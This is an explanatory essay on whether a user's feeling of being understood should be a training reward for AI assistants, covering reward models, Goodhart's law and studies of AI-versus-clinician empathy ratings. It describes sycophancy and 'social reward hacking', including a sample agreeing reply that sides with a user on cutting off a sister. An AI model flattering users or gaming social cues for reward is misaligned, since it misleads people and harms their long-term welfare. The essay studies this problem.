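# Should users' feeling of being understood be a training target for AI assistants?

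## What is the feeling of being understood, and what would it mean to train on it?

Felt understanding is a person's own report that someone, or an AI, understood them. Psychologists have long studied it in couples, families and friendships. It now matters for AI too, because people take personal troubles to AI assistants (chat programs that run on large language models) and developers adjust those assistants based on how people react to their replies. Some developers already use rewards that estimate how understood a user feels. Knowing what can cause the feeling helps in judging whether they should.

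Suppose a user sends an assistant this message: "My sister told our parents I'd lost my job before I was ready to tell them. We had a huge row last night and I said some things I regret. I'm thinking of cutting contact. Should I?"

The assistant could write back: "I'm so sorry. Family fights hurt like nothing else, and everything you're feeling is valid. Be kind to yourself tonight." This comforting reply would work just as well after a quarrel with a brother about money or with an aunt about a wedding.

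Or the assistant could write: "That news was yours to tell, and she took the choice away from you. But the row was last night and you already regret part of it. I wouldn't cut contact. I'd tell her how it hurt you, and apologise for your part." This candid reply offers little comfort. In it, the assistant identifies what the user probably minds most and disagrees with the plan to cut contact.

The assistant could also reply, "Yes, cut her off. She betrayed you, and you don't owe her another conversation." This reply agrees with the user but shows no understanding of anything beyond the answer they were leaning towards.

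Any of these could leave the user feeling understood. The comforting reply relies on warmth, meaning wording that signals care and good intent, such as validation, informality and reassurance. Warmth is mostly a matter of style, but style is hard to separate from content. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates a difference in tone with two answers to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt answer is to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one opens by acknowledging the stress, but it also differs in content, because it suggests picking the one or two points that matter most, which is better advice.

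The candid reply depends on empathic accuracy, which is how correctly a listener has grasped what the other person thinks and feels. The psychologist William Ickes and colleagues developed a way to score it in the early 1990s. As *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* describes the method, one person reports what they were thinking and feeling at a particular moment, and someone else guesses. The score depends on how closely the guess matches the report, not on whether the first person felt understood. An assistant could therefore guess correctly without making the user feel understood, or guess wrong so kindly that the user doesn't notice. A correct grasp of the whole situation would also include the sister's side, which the assistant hasn't heard.

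The agreeing reply makes the user feel understood by taking their side. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* proposes that speakers conflate agreement with good listening, so a listener who disagrees seems to have listened badly. Agreement is sometimes right. If the sister had spent years stealing from the user, an accurate listener might well recommend cutting contact. The problem is sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it.

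### The idea in relationship psychology

Relationship researchers usually treat feeling understood as one part of perceived partner responsiveness, a concept Reis, Clark and Holmes set out in 2004. *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science* (Reis, 2007) restates it as the belief that partners are "cognizant of, sensitive to, and behaviorally supportive of the self". The concept grew out of a model of intimacy that Reis and Phil Shaver published in 1988. In that model, felt understanding is the belief that a partner knows one's core features, validation is the sense that the partner values those features, and caring is the sense that the partner supports one's important needs. *Spanish adaptation of the perceived responsiveness and insensitivity scale* (Alonso-Ferres, Valor-Segura and Williamson, 2025) defines responsiveness more briefly, as the extent to which someone feels understood,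 validated and cared for by an intimate partner.

These parts can occur separately. In *On Creating Deeper Relationship Bonds*, Auger, Thai and colleagues (2024) describe feeling understood as believing that the other person "gets" one's perspective. For one experiment, they wrote two accounts of a couple called Jane and Mike. In one, Mike intuitively understands who Jane is but sometimes isn't supportive. In the other, he cares for her deeply but sometimes doesn't understand her. Validation is also easy to confuse with agreement. Saying "Anyone would be hurt by that" validates the user's feelings about the sister without taking a position on cutting contact.

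Psychologists ask about the perception as well as the partner's conduct because, as Reis explains, nobody has direct access to a partner's thoughts, so everyone has to infer whether the partner understands. He also argues that the perception affects the relationship more directly, because a partner's support works largely by making the other person feel supported. He accepts that the support itself matters, since it helps create the perception. That link matters for training because, while a spouse who understood nothing would struggle to keep up the impression of understanding for years, a training process that scores a great many replies can find whatever wording produces the impression, whether or not the assistant understands the user.

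Unlike an assistant answering a first message, a partner also has a history with the person and probably a future. The related concept of feeling heard may suit a single chat better. Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023), in *Feeling heard*, define it as the feeling that others receive one's communication with attention, empathy, respect and a spirit of mutual understanding. They call it more concrete than perceived responsiveness because it arises from a specific interaction. When a developer asks users after a conversation whether they felt understood, the answers probably capture something between feeling heard and perceived responsiveness.

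### Who can report it

Only the person the assistant is replying to can report feeling understood. The user with the sister knows whether a reply addressed what mattered. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) regard feedback from the person in the conversation as the ideal, but acknowledge that it is difficult to collect. Researchers therefore often have third-party raters (crowdworkers or experts) judge replies written to someone else. Sometimes they use a language model as the judge.

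Third-party raters can judge perceived empathy, meaning how empathic a reply seems. Recipients can rate this too, but it is different from whether they felt understood. A third party reading the three replies above has no quarrel with the sister, so they may not notice that the candid reply identified what was bothering the user, and they have less reason to be pleased when the assistant takes the user's side.

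Empathy is also a loose term. Suh and colleagues break perceived empathy into seven dimensions, including whether the assistant seems to read the user's emotions, seems to follow the user's reasoning, and remembers what came earlier in the conversation. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026), chatbot users spoke of understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping. So two people who both give a reply four out of five for empathy may have rated different things.

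Training needs far more judgements than recipients can comfortably provide. A developer can instead get them from a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and generates reports of how the user feels. Each report is a prediction of what someone who had written the user's message would say, so it is useful only to the extent that it agrees with the reports of actual recipients.

### How reward training works

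An assistant starts as a base model, a network that developers have trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given the message about the sister, a base model might just continue it, as though it were the start of a forum post. Developers turn the base model into an assistant in stages. Lambert explains these stages at length, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them more briefly for ChatGPT.

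They begin by fine-tuning on examples: they take conversations with good replies, from people or from other models, and adjust the model until it tends to answer in that manner. Then they collect judgements. People see two replies to the same message and choose the better one, or they rate a single reply. From these judgements developers fit a reward model, a separate network that takes in a message and a reply and puts out one number, the reward. The standard assumption linking numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry model,

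$$P(\text{a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two replies. Equal rewards mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the numbers that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

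The last stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that highly scored replies become more likely and poorly scored ones less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that the quantity they push up is

$$r - \lambda D$$

where $D$ measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from the starting model's and $\lambda$ sets how much that costs. In mathematics or programming they can often swap the reward model for a program that checks whether the answer is right. No such check exists for advice about a sister.

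Developers can train on felt understanding by asking people to judge which reply would make them feel more understood, or by using a simulator's report of that feeling as the reward. They may also train on it without choosing to. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, argues that training on short-horizon preferences reinforces whatever seems most supportive in the moment, often through agreement, validation of the user's framing and face-saving language. If so, a developer who tunes an assistant on ordinary user preferences already trains on something close to felt understanding.

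### Four uses of a measure

"Training on" a measure can mean quite different things. Take some invented scores out of ten for the replies about the sister:

| Reply | Felt understanding | Soundness of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 7 | 4 |
| Candid | 6 | 9 |
| Agreeing | 9 | 3 |

A developer can make felt understanding the thing to maximise. Training then favours the agreeing reply, and the right-hand column plays no part.

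Felt understanding can instead be one of several terms in a weighted sum. OpenAI describes a similar sum of signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and stresses that the weights shape the model's behaviour. If the two columns get equal weight, the candid reply wins with 15 points, against 12 for the agreeing reply and 11 for the comforting one. If felt understanding gets three times the weight of soundness, the agreeing reply beats the candid one 30 to 27.

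Felt understanding can also serve as a minimum. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes the idea from Herbert Simon's work on satisficing, which holds that people pursue their main goal and need everything else only to be good enough. The developer maximises soundness while requiring felt understanding to reach some threshold. If the threshold is 5, the candid reply wins, but if it is 8, only the agreeing reply qualifies, and the minimum in effect becomes a target again.

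Setting a minimum for a measure is mathematically similar to including it in a weighted sum, except that its weight is not fixed. The weight falls to zero when the assistant scores above the threshold, so there is no further pressure to raise the score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies this while the model is generating its reply, without retraining. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) treats the reinforcement learning version. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* suggests setting the threshold for harmlessness by sorting replies into bands by reward and having GPT-4 judge what share of each band is acceptable. For felt understanding, the natural judges would be the people receiving the replies.

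Finally, developers can keep felt understanding out of the reward and only monitor it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch. But if a company trains ten versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best felt-understanding score, it has still optimised for that score, though far more weakly than reinforcement learning would have.

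### Goodhart's law and the user's welfare

The strength of the pressure matters because of Goodhart's law. As the economist Charles Goodhart put it, in wording Lambert quotes, a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. In other words, a measure that people optimise tends to stop tracking what it stood for. Felt understanding would be a proxy of this kind, a measure that developers use in place of what matters.

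In the example of the sister, a curt assistant may at first earn more reward by attending to what the user actually wrote, which improves both the feeling of being understood and the assistant's grasp of the situation. Once those gains run out, the assistant may only be able to earn more by softening its wording and siding with the user, and the algorithm can't distinguish these sources of reward. Lambert calls this pattern over-optimization, in which the true objective improves and then worsens as the proxy keeps rising. He distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized assistant would still make new users feel understood. The drift penalty restrains this process, but it doesn't make the feeling a better proxy for understanding.

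*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes "social reward hacking," in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that satisfy a short-term reward, such as positive ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it.

Optimizing the reward can widen two gaps. The reward only estimates what recipients would report, and better data from real recipients can narrow that gap. What recipients report may also differ from what is good for them, and collecting more of the same reports won't narrow that gap. Goodhart's law doesn't predict how wide either gap will become or how soon, so estimating that requires evidence.

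"Good for them" refers to user welfare, meaning how well the user's life goes, including their health, judgement and relationships, and not just their mood right after a chat. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), which criticises the narrow focus on immediate preferences, divides well-being into cognitive capacity, relational health, affective well-being, and agency and identity. For the user with the sister, this would mean checking some months later whether they can still think through a family quarrel, whether they have people close to them, how they feel from day to day, and whether the decision about contact was their own. These criteria don't presume a reconciliation, since a user who breaks with an abusive sister may do better on all of them.

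*Position* points out that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes, and that these outcomes are hard to turn into the dense signals that training needs. The feeling of being understood is appealing as a proxy largely because users can report it within seconds of reading a reply.

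## Do raters find AI replies more empathic than clinicians' replies?

Raters mostly find AI replies more empathic than clinicians' when they read written replies addressed to someone else. Researchers have tested this mainly in medicine, where they can compare an AI's answer with one that a doctor or nurse actually gave.

The best-known study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), used 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers with verified credentials reply. A physician had answered each question in October 2022. That December, the researchers entered each one into a new session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They removed phrases that revealed the AI, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", and shuffled the order of the answers. Three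 health professionals from a team of five then evaluated each pair of answers, for a total of 585 evaluations. They chose the better answer and rated both for quality and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided" on a scale from 1 to 5.

The raters preferred the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time. Averaged over the three raters, 45.1% of the chatbot's answers scored 4 ("empathetic") or higher, against 4.6% of the physicians'. The mean score was 3.65 for the chatbot and 2.15 for the physicians. The chatbot's answers were also longer, averaging 211 words against the physicians' 52.

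One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear this, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the signs that would mean they should see a doctor, and ended by saying that blindness was unlikely. Raters gave ChatGPT's reply 4.67 for empathy and the physician's 2.33, even though the physician had addressed the person's fear sooner. In another case, about a head injury, the raters thought the information in the physician's reply was slightly better, but all three still preferred ChatGPT's.

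The raters were also coauthors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge could have biased them.

### Pooling the studies

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, searched for similar studies published up to November 2024 and found 15, nearly all of which tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 13 of the 15, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the healthcare professionals. In the other two, both about dermatology, the professionals scored higher.

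The reviewers could also pool 13 studies, though not the same 13. They included one of the dermatology studies and excluded a cancer study that favoured AI, because it had tested several models on the same questions. To combine results from different scales, they used the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. The pooled value was 0.87 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). Researchers commonly call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

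A more intuitive version of the same number is the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply outscores a randomly chosen human one. Suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between one AI score and one human score then averages 0.87. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. The AI reply wins whenever the difference is above zero, and zero lies $0.87/\sqrt{2} = 0.615$ standard deviations below the average difference. Writing $\Phi$ for the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point,

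$$P(\text{AI reply scores higher}) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.87}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.615) \approx 0.73$$

So the AI reply is rated more empathic about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 65% and 80%. Howcroft and colleagues also describe the gap as about two points on a ten-point scale, which is right if scores have a standard deviation of about 2.3.

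The average conceals a lot of disagreement. Any set of studies will differ somewhat by chance, because each has a limited number of replies and raters. The statistic $I^2$ estimates how much of the variation goes beyond that:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}$$

Here $k$ is the number of studies, and $Q$ is the sum of their results' squared distances from the pooled average, with more weight given to precise studies. If all 13 studies measured the same effect, $Q$ would be around 12. The review's $I^2$ was 97%, which implies a $Q$ of around 400, so nearly all the variation comes from real differences between the studies.

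The variance between studies shows how large those differences are, which $I^2$ does not. For the nine GPT-4 studies, the review reports an average effect of 1.03 and a between-study variance of 0.19, or a standard deviation of 0.44. Allowing for uncertainty in the average as well, the true effect in another study of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to a little over 2. The confidence interval of 0.71 to 1.35 is much narrower because it covers only the average effect.

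### Why the results differ

The 13 pooled results are below, with the formula above applied to each in the last column.

| Questions | Human side | Model | Standardized mean difference | Chance that AI scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complaints | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| Medical questions on Reddit | Volunteer physicians | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
| Laboratory results | Physicians | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
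| German medical advice site | Specialist physicians | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
| Thyroid conditions | Surgeons | GPT-4 | 1.42 | 84% |
| Mental health on social media | Licensed professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Breast reconstruction | Surgeons and advanced practice providers | GPT-4 | 0.83 | 72% |
| Autism | Physicians | GPT-4 | 0.80 | 71% |
| Outpatient reception | Nurses | GPT-3.5, supervised | 0.79 | 71% |
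| Internal medicine messages | Physicians, nurses and other staff | GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Dermatology | Dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

The choice of model explains at most some of this. The four GPT-3.5 studies average 0.51 and the nine GPT-4 studies 1.03, but the difference could be due to chance. Results for other models were mixed. Howcroft and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude outscored the oncologists in the cancer study, as both GPT models did, and that Google's Gemini Pro was about level with ChatGPT on the laboratory results. But on the autism questions, which were in Chinese, *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* reports average empathy scores of 3.64 for ChatGPT, 3.13 for physicians and 3.11 for ERNIE Bot, a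 Chinese chatbot. In the dermatology study that the reviewers couldn't pool, coders counted empathic phrases in replies from dermatologists and from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. The dermatologists used more of them overall, though the model used more expressions of compassion. Med-PaLM 2 hadn't been told to be empathic, but neither had most of the chatbots that were rated more empathic than clinicians.

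The human side of the comparison probably matters more. Clinicians were writing to their own patients, with access to the medical records, in only two of the 15 studies. The results of these two, 0.48 in the internal medicine study and −0.99 in the pooled dermatology study, are both well below the average. Two studies can't settle the matter, but these come closest to what patients get when they write to their own doctor.

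The multiple sclerosis study was the only one to use an established questionnaire, the ten-item Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, which is scored from 10 to 50. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than the doctors, about 3% of the range, whereas the gap in Ayers and colleagues' study was more than a third of its scale's range. The questionnaire may not explain the smaller gap, because the study used only four patient emails and also differed from the others in its disease and doctors. CARE is also meant for in-person consultations, and nobody has validated it for judging text alone.

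A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, 2026), adds less evidence than it seems to. It found ten studies and pooled four of them, for a standardized mean difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60) and an $I^2$ of 73%. Three of the four, on the German advice site, autism and multiple sclerosis, are already in the table. The fourth is a useful addition because it shows another group of specialists matching the chatbot. It compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists on inflammatory bowel disease and found practically no gap, 3.98 against 3.95 out of 5. The pooled estimate of 1.02 is hard to reconcile with Howcroft and colleagues' figures, which give the first three studies a simple average of 0.80. Adding a fourth study near zero would lower that to about 0.6. Richter reports having to impute some of the variances, which may explain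 part of the discrepancy.

### Longer replies

ChatGPT wrote four times as much as the Reddit physicians, and Ayers and colleagues accept that their raters may have mistaken length for empathy. To check, they looked separately at the physicians' longer answers. The raters preferred the chatbot 71.4% of the time when the physician's answer was above the median length, and 62.0% of the time when it was in the longest quarter. The physicians' empathy scores rose with length but stayed below the chatbot's.

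This check is weaker than it sounds. The longest quarter of the physicians' answers starts at about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168. The researchers were still mostly comparing short answers with long ones, and even so, the chatbot's lead shrank.

Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave brief answers as well as full ones. Medical students rated the chatbot answers, full and brief combined, 2.9 for empathy on average, against 2.0 for answers from surgeons and other providers. Howcroft and colleagues report that the brief answers alone did not differ significantly from the providers' (P = .125). But the study had only ten questions, and the brief answers still scored somewhat higher, so it could easily have missed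 a real advantage.

Some evidence also suggests that length alone doesn't raise empathy ratings. Suh and colleagues had people rate their own live conversations with AI systems, 695 in all, and found no significant link between the length of the AI's replies and its empathy ratings. But those replies averaged almost 1,400 characters, so the result is weak evidence about how a long reply compares with a two-line one.

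Length and empathy are hard to separate because a longer reply has room for more of what people count as empathic. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), trained students coded 65 of Ayers and colleagues' exchanges for 13 features, without knowing who had written each reply. ChatGPT's answers contained more validation and reassurance and more signs of listening to the particular person. The widest gap was in how hurried the writer seemed, where the physicians averaged 2.42 on a three-point scale and ChatGPT 1.11. A doctor who replies in 17 words can hardly avoid seeming hurried. Someone who wanted attention might reasonably mind that, so length isn't purely a source of error in the ratings. But a model can produce 200 words in seconds, so a reader who takes the length of its reply as a sign of effort is mistaken.

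### Strangers as raters

In the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the people who asked the questions never rated the answers. The raters were health professionals, students, lay people or "patient proxies", meaning patients who judged replies to other people's questions. The reviewers acknowledge that the patients who asked might have scored the replies differently.

In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of rater can matter. They collected 4,257 written consultations between Chinese oncologists and people with cancer, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. A panel of three oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients then rated both sets of replies. The table gives the share of replies each panel rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy.

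| Type of message | Panel | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Deciding on treatment | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Deciding on treatment | Patients | 70% | 17% |

Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's long replies gave the oncologists "a false sense of empathy" and made it hard for patients to find the important part. Another possibility is that the patients noticed how well each reply fitted the case. The physicians already knew many of the people writing to them, while GPT-4 had only the messages. When a patient with a history of breast cancer complained of persistent back pain, GPT-4 attributed it to muscles and joints, while a physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. The patient panel rated 51% of GPT-4's treatment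 replies at least "moderately trustworthy", compared with 93% of the physicians'. If that is the explanation, the patients' empathy scores reflected how well the replies grasped the situation, while the oncologists' scores reflected thoroughness and tone. However, the patient panel was small, and its members, like the oncologists, were judging replies to other people.

Patients sometimes rate ChatGPT's replies above doctors'. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, the study of the German advice site, the 64 patients gave ChatGPT 4.18 for empathy and the specialists 2.70. Howcroft and colleagues report that, on thyroid questions, patients favoured ChatGPT more strongly than surgeons did. In the lupus study, patients who read the replies in English clearly preferred ChatGPT's, but those who read them in Chinese had no significant preference.

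Ruben and colleagues asked 1,454 people online to imagine that they had written the question, which put them a little closer to the recipient's position. In the direct comparison, ChatGPT averaged 3.25 and the physicians 2.60, a gap of 0.65 points, compared with 1.5 in Ayers and colleagues' study. The gap was about one point when the scores were broken down by what participants believed about the author, which also affected their ratings. These participants were lay people, which may explain the smaller gap. They also read a single reply each, as people who write to a doctor or an assistant usually do. Ayers and colleagues' raters saw both replies side by side, and a terse answer probably looks colder next to a long, sympathetic one.

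It is also unclear what raters took "empathy" to mean. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, most of them a single question. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, a popular article by one of the review's authors, describes the tools as validated, but the review counts only one that was. One study asked "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" Others asked about compassion, or about consideration for the patient's perspective. Howcroft and colleagues accept that this makes the results hard to interpret, but defend pooling them on the basis that each study compared AI and human replies directly. Those comparisons address the differences in scale, but the pooled result still combines different meanings of empathy. Since strangers often can't tell whether a reply identified what was worrying the writer, these single questions probably measure mainly warmth.

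Strangers may also miss more serious faults. According to Richter, physicians in the German study flagged a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, and the patients rated those answers highly. ChatGPT gave fewer such answers than the human experts did, so the finding casts more doubt on the ratings than on the model. Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026) argue in *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on Richter's review, that this finding should carry more weight in deployment decisions than the size of the empathy gap.

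Blinding also probably doesn't always work. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of advice about medicines, three evaluators tried to pick out the chatbot's replies. One got 69 out of 70 right and the other two got all 70. If raters in other studies could tell as easily, their opinions of AI may have affected their scores. This wouldn't necessarily have raised the chatbots' scores, since people tend to give a reply less credit when they believe an AI wrote it.

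### Forums, text and health

Six of the 15 studies took material from public forums, so the models might have been trained on some of those exchanges. Howcroft and colleagues consider this a minor problem because any one exchange is a tiny part of the training data and models rarely reproduce text exactly. They add that copying the human answers would have lowered the chatbots' scores. Those are fair points about contamination, but Ruben and colleagues think forum doctors are not a reasonable comparison. These doctors were writing anonymously and unpaid to strangers they had no professional responsibility for, and may write quite differently to their own patients.

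Howick defends the comparison on different grounds. Doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and records, and at least a third of general practitioners report burnout. He finds it unsurprising that doctors working under these conditions sound less empathic than a machine. If he is right, the studies measure working conditions as much as ability. They would still be informative for a patient whose real alternative to a chatbot is a rushed doctor, but they don't show that AI is better at empathy than a doctor with time to write.

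In every comparison, the raters judged text. One study turned the AI's replies into speech for the patients, but the empathy raters read transcripts. Howcroft and colleagues argue that the results are relevant to written communication, which clinicians increasingly use. They also propose trials by telephone, which accounts for 26% of general practice appointments. Neither review found a study comparing a voice assistant with clinicians.

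Most studies also looked at a single question and answer. Mishuris and colleagues point out that empathy in real care includes timing and adjusting to what the patient says next. The inflammatory bowel disease study in Richter's review included some exchanges with several turns, and there the raters found ChatGPT less empathic than the doctors.

None of the 15 studies measured whether patients' health improved. Howcroft and colleagues argue that a difference of about 20% is large enough to suggest clinical relevance. That is a reason to run a trial, but a rating gap of any size can't show that patients understood the advice, followed it or recovered. Richter found no randomized trials of how AI replies affect communication between doctors and patients, and no study that followed patients over time. Studies of whether human clinicians' empathy improves health address a separate question.

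### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the pooled figures apply to chatbots from 2022 to 2024. Two studies from 2026 used GPT-5, and their results conflict.

The first, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, again used Reddit, comparing replies from GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with replies by users whom the forum had tagged as physicians. Assessors judged whether each reply met the standard in ten areas, including empathy. The physicians' replies received more negative ratings than the AI replies in every area except the use of references. Assessors were more likely to find GPT-5's replies lacking in empathy than Gemini's.

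The other study had a much stronger human comparison group. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) invented three cases of patients close to death in intensive care, with 15 questions from patients or their families. Intensive care specialists, all with more than ten years' experience, wrote answers after being told to be clear and empathic. GPT-5 answered with a similar instruction, and different specialists revised its drafts. Thirty health professionals and 15 lay people then rated all the answers without knowing where they came from.

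GPT-5 had no clear advantage over the specialists. Health professionals gave both a median empathy score of 3.2. Lay people gave GPT-5 a 3.3 and the specialists a 3.0. That difference was not significant in the main analysis, but a secondary analysis found a small, significant difference. GPT-5's answers were shorter than the specialists' this time, and length did not predict the ratings in any group. The revised drafts scored much higher, with 4.3 from health professionals and 4.1 from lay people. Since no specialist revised a colleague's draft, we can't tell from this study whether the improvement came from the AI's contribution or from having a second person work on the text.

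The study was small, and its raters often disagreed with one another. It also differs from the Reddit study in language, subject and instructions, so the contrast between the two is only suggestive. But it fits the older results, in which the chatbots' lead was widest over forum volunteers and complaints staff, and narrow or nonexistent over several groups of specialists. The ratings may depend as much on who wrote the human replies, and what they were asked to do, as on which model wrote the AI replies.

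## Do recipients feel understood when they know an AI wrote the reply?

Recipients do feel understood when they know an AI wrote the reply, though usually less than when they believe a person wrote the same words. The clinician comparisons couldn't show this, because most of the raters read replies to other people and didn't know who had written them. Someone using an AI assistant, by contrast, reads a reply meant for them and knows an AI wrote it.

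### Who wrote the reply, and who people think wrote it

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of being told who wrote it. People recruited online described a complex situation they were dealing with, then later read a reply from either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers told each of them that the reply came from a person or from the AI, which was false for two of the four groups. They matched the replies for length, which the Reddit comparison had not done. The final sample of 456 people rated how far the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The average of these six ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, was the score for feeling heard.

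A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, re-ran the analysis on the study's public data. Replies actually written by the AI averaged 5.74 for feeling heard, and replies written by people averaged 5.17, a standardized mean difference of about 0.41. But replies labelled as AI averaged 5.13, and replies labelled as human averaged 5.81, a standardized difference of 0.49 in the other direction. The AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount whether the AI or a person had written the reply, so the two effects can be added. The last column below gives their sum, which estimates how an AI reply labelled as AI compares with a human reply labelled as human.

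| Rating (1 to 7) | Effect of AI authorship | Effect of AI label | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| The reply captured what I said | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| I feel connected to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

Wakslak said in a University of Southern California news release (2024) that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out" for feeling heard. Only the AI's advantage in capturing what people had said comes close to statistical significance. The human writers were untrained strangers, so the result suggests that a disclosed chatbot does about as well as a stranger who is trying to be kind, not as well as a friend or a therapist.

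Yin and colleagues found that Bing Chat guessed recipients' emotions more accurately than people did. Recipients had rated how strongly they felt six emotions, and Bing Chat and the human writers guessed those ratings. One mother, who was considering sending her son to live with his father, rated her sadness 7 and her anger 5. Bing Chat guessed 6 and 4, and its guesses for all six of her ratings were off by 0.83 points on average. Guessing these ratings accurately is empathic accuracy in the strict sense, although it covers only emotions.

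The replies were also very warm, often in a formulaic way. Of the ten AI replies that *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* prints, seven contain the words "You deserve". Someone who couldn't decide whether to repair or replace a truck read that "Both options have pros and cons, and it's not easy to decide", an accurate summary that adds nothing. In a follow-up study, third-party raters found that the AI gave more emotional support than the human writers and fewer practical suggestions. So the experiment can't show how much of the AI's advantage came from its grasp of the situation and how much from its warmth.

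### What the label takes away

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) varied only the stated author of a reply. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply. The researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Participants found the replies attributed to a person more empathic and supportive, and had more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them.

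The difference was moderate. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, gives it as 0.34 standard deviations in the original study. Zhao repeated that study as a class project with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 272 participants, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Replies labeled as human received an average empathy score of 9.15 out of 10, compared with 8.46 for those labeled as AI. So a better model didn't remove the gap, but people still rated replies very highly when they thought an AI wrote them.

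Other experiments found penalties of a similar size. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, everyone talked to the same chatbot, and those who knew it was an AI rated its support about half a standard deviation lower than those who thought it was human. When the researchers told the second group the truth, that group's ratings also fell. For medical advice, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a smaller empathy gap of 0.27. Advice attributed to a doctor working with an AI did no better than advice attributed to the AI alone. The label didn't affect how easy readers found the advice to understand.

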